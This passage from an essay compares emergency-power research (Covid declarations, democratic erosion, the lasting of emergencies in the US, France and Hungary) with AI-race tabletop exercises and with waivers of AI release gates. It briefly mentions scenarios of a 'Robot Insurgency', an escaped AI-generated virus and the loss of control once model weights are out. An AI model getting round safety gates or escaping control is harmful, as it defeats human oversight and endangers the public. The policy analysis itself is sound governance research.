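Schmitt thought somebody has to judge whether the situation is still normal. The first months of Covid-19 were an unusually good test of how governments make that judgment, because they all faced the same virus. In *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020) collected data on 180 states from 1 January to 12 June 2020. Of these, 101 declared an emergency. The other 79 did not, though a few of those cases were unclear and some countries, such as Egypt, already had an emergency in force. They analysed the data with a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, with one observation per state per day.

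They found no significant link between the number of Covid deaths in a country and its decision to declare an emergency. In 50 states, the declaration came before anyone there had died. States were more likely to declare an emergency if others in their region had, and this predicted declarations better than deaths did. The strongest finding was that weak democracies were the most likely to declare one. Dictatorships mostly had the powers already, and established democracies seem to have found a declaration too politically damaging. Trinidad and Tobago did not declare an emergency, although the model's other measures suggested it was very likely to. Its prime minister said a declaration would only give the police more power and citizens fewer rights.

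This fits Schmitt's claim that a decision, rather than a measurable fact, begins an emergency. The decisions may still have had good reasons behind them, because governments need to prepare for an epidemic before people start dying. The study's main weakness is that it counts only formal declarations made in the first wave. Some governments imposed similar restrictions through ordinary health law or executive decrees, and Agamben would consider this the more important development.

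Duties to inform others did not work well either. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights requires a state that suspends some of those rights in an emergency to notify the other parties, but Lundgren and colleagues found that only a small minority had done so.

### Whether emergencies damage democracy

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020; journal version 2021), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. This is a relative increase. If a country had a 4 per cent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year (an invented figure), its chance in an emergency year would be 7 per cent. At those rates, most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

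The estimate also depends on how the researchers made it. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), gave 59 per cent for the same number of countries over the same period. The fever in its title is a sensible warning about cause, because a state of emergency can weaken a democracy but can also be a sign that it was already in trouble.

Turkey illustrates the difficulty. Its government declared an emergency after the failed coup of July 2016. Before the emergency ended two years later, the government had dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and held a referendum on expanding the president's powers. The emergency clearly helped President Erdoğan gain power, but he had been weakening the courts and the press for years and might have found another way to continue. A statistical model can control for a country's wealth or its history of coups, but not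 for what its president wanted before the emergency.

Crises may lead to democratic decline mainly through routes other than emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in a Chicago law review, tentatively concludes that terrorism is more likely to harm a democracy through a larger repressive apparatus or populist politics than through emergency powers.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparative study reports a clear link between emergencies and faster democratic erosion in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. The study chose these five countries because of their troubles, so it cannot show how common the link is. South Korea also shows that the person who declares an emergency may not control it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, members of parliament climbed fences to get past the police and voted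 to end it within three hours. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. He had decided that there was an exception but could not keep his decision in force, so by Schmitt's own definition he was not sovereign.

Natural disasters are better for studying cause and effect because governments do not choose when they happen. In research on up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. This surprised them, and they thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Countries do not get their constitutions at random,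 so some third factor, such as a history of bad government, could explain both results. Still, the study does not support the usual argument for broad emergency powers, that speed saves lives.

### How long emergencies last

The United States has some of the longest-running declared emergencies in the world. In 1973 a Senate committee found that the country had been under a declared emergency since 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. By mid-2025 nearly fifty national emergencies were in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have kept renewing the emergency.

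The time limit fails because the person who benefits from the power also renews it. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border. Lührmann and Rooney, in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, warned at the time that the declaration posed real risks, though they considered American democracy much more robust than Turkey's.

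Most of the long-lived emergencies provide the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, so few Americans notice them. They fit Agamben's description of an exceptional power that has become a routine tool, though they are hardly a permanent suspension of the constitution. Trump's 2025 tariffs relied on the same statute as the sanctions until the Supreme Court stopped him.

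The French parliament extended the November 2015 state of emergency six times, and police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant. Within weeks of the emergency's start, officials also put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest before an international conference in Paris, although the emergency was declared in response to terrorism.

On 30 October 2017, two days before the emergency ended, a new law made four types of emergency power part of ordinary law. Officials could set up security zones around events, close places of worship, restrict the movements of suspects and search homes. The new versions were milder. A judge had to approve each search, and officials could no longer confine a suspect to his house, only to an area at least as large as his town. The powers were meant as an experiment and were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended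 them by seven months and then, in July 2021, made them permanent. The French case therefore supports Agamben's view that emergency powers tend to last and Dyzenhaus's view that judges can check them.

The pandemic emergencies mostly ended, but at different times. Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022) found that all 50 US states had declared an emergency and that half had ended theirs by 25 February 2022. The emergency was still active in 12 of the 14 states where Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, but in only 8 of the 23 that Republicans controlled. The spread of the virus did not differ so sharply by party, so politics evidently influenced when an emergency ended. Congress ended the national Covid emergency in April 2023, with President Biden's signature.

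France let its special pandemic powers lapse in the summer of 2022. Hungary came closer to what Agamben feared. In May 2022, days before its Covid emergency was due to end, the government amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify an emergency, then declared one over Ukraine. This allowed the government to keep ruling by decree, which it was still doing three years later.

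In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) measured how quickly civil liberties and the quality of institutions returned to their previous level across 850 emergencies, which is more useful than the official end date. A fair share of countries recovered very rapidly, while others took a long time or may never have recovered in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency. The measure covers everything that affected liberty in those years, so some slow recoveries may have had other causes.

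These results contradict Agamben's claim that the exception *everywhere* becomes the rule, but they are consistent with a weaker claim about some countries and some powers. How much good rules help is less clear. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, there is no strong indication that constitutional safeguards can limit abuse. It contrasts Mexico, which has declared an emergency only once, in 1942, with countries that have lived under near-permanent emergencies despite their safeguards. Egypt's 2014 constitution limits an emergency to three months with one renewal, so the government sometimes let one lapse for a day or two and then declared another.

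### Exercises about AI races

No country has had to choose between a safety test and winning an AI race in wartime, so some researchers have asked people to act out such choices. Intelligence Rising, one of the older exercises, is a tabletop game in which players run governments and AI companies competing to build more powerful systems. In 2024 its organisers described 43 games from the previous four years. They reported that races made the simulated world less stable and that cooperation between rivals was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, but that agreements were often fragile. These are the organisers' impressions, not a count of how often players skipped a safety test, and the games took place before the models and break-ins of 2026.

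*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants acted as advisers to the US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

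The participants disagreed about whether to race. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American work or obstructing China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's normal procedures.

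This is the closest thing in these exercises to an override, and it gives some support to the prediction that decision-makers will waive gates when someone calls a threat existential. But it also shows that whether the prediction holds depends on what they believe about the technology. The participants were making recommendations that no real president had to act on, and they wanted to shorten general government procedures, not waive a safety test that a model had failed.

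In a European exercise, officials had formal authority but too little information. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

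The ministers had no reliable way to assess the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that they had backed the wrong project. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating whether they were in one. Schmitt's sovereign would have settled that question at once, but these officials would have preferred a rule written in advance. In the second round, another developer published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost most of its leverage.

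RAND has run other exercises in the same series. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, convened a simulated committee of the National Security Council four times for a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes and causes a pandemic. In all these exercises, the organisers ask officials what the government should do. The exercises are poor evidence about who would decide in a real emergency, because the organisers settled that when they assigned the roles. For example, a chief executive who refuses to hand over a model appears only if the organisers include one in the scenario.

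### Applying the findings to a release gate

The figure of 13 per cent is a poor guide to AI safety reviews, because it describes governments under constitutions and most of the American gates are not law. Evidence on how emergency clauses are written is a better guide, because anyone writing a waiver clause faces the same questions about grounds, powers and renewal. Broad grounds for an emergency were associated with more unlawful conduct, ease of declaring one with more harm to rights, and large executive powers with a slower recovery. The American record also shows that yearly renewal achieves little if the holder of the power signs it. A chief AI officer's waiver under M-25-21 works the same way.

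The finding about neighbours probably also applies to AI companies, since they watch their rivals at least as closely as governments watch theirs. Several of their safety policies already let them respond to a competitor's weaker safeguards. Companies can also copy each other's caution, as when Anthropic paused some training shortly after OpenAI did.

Evidence on how long emergencies last applies least well to AI. When an emergency ends, people can go out again and the police need a warrant again, though nobody gets back the time they lost. Waiving the usual approval for a medicine is a closer comparison. In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration issued an emergency authorisation that let doctors give hydroxychloroquine to some Covid patients without that approval. It revoked the authorisation in June, after trials suggested that the drug did not work. The waiver ended once the reason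 for it was gone, as Dyzenhaus would want, and hospitals could stop giving the drug the same day.

A company can withdraw a model in much the same way if it runs only on the company's own machines, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But withdrawing the model doesn't undo what users have already done with it, including any break-ins or any copies they trained on its answers. If the company has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, people who already have a copy can keep using it after the waiver ends. A seven-day waiver could then have permanent effects and still look like a success in data on duration. In the invented case of the minister and the hospitals, limiting use to named hospitals could therefore matter more than the seven-day limit, provided the weights stay on the company's machines.
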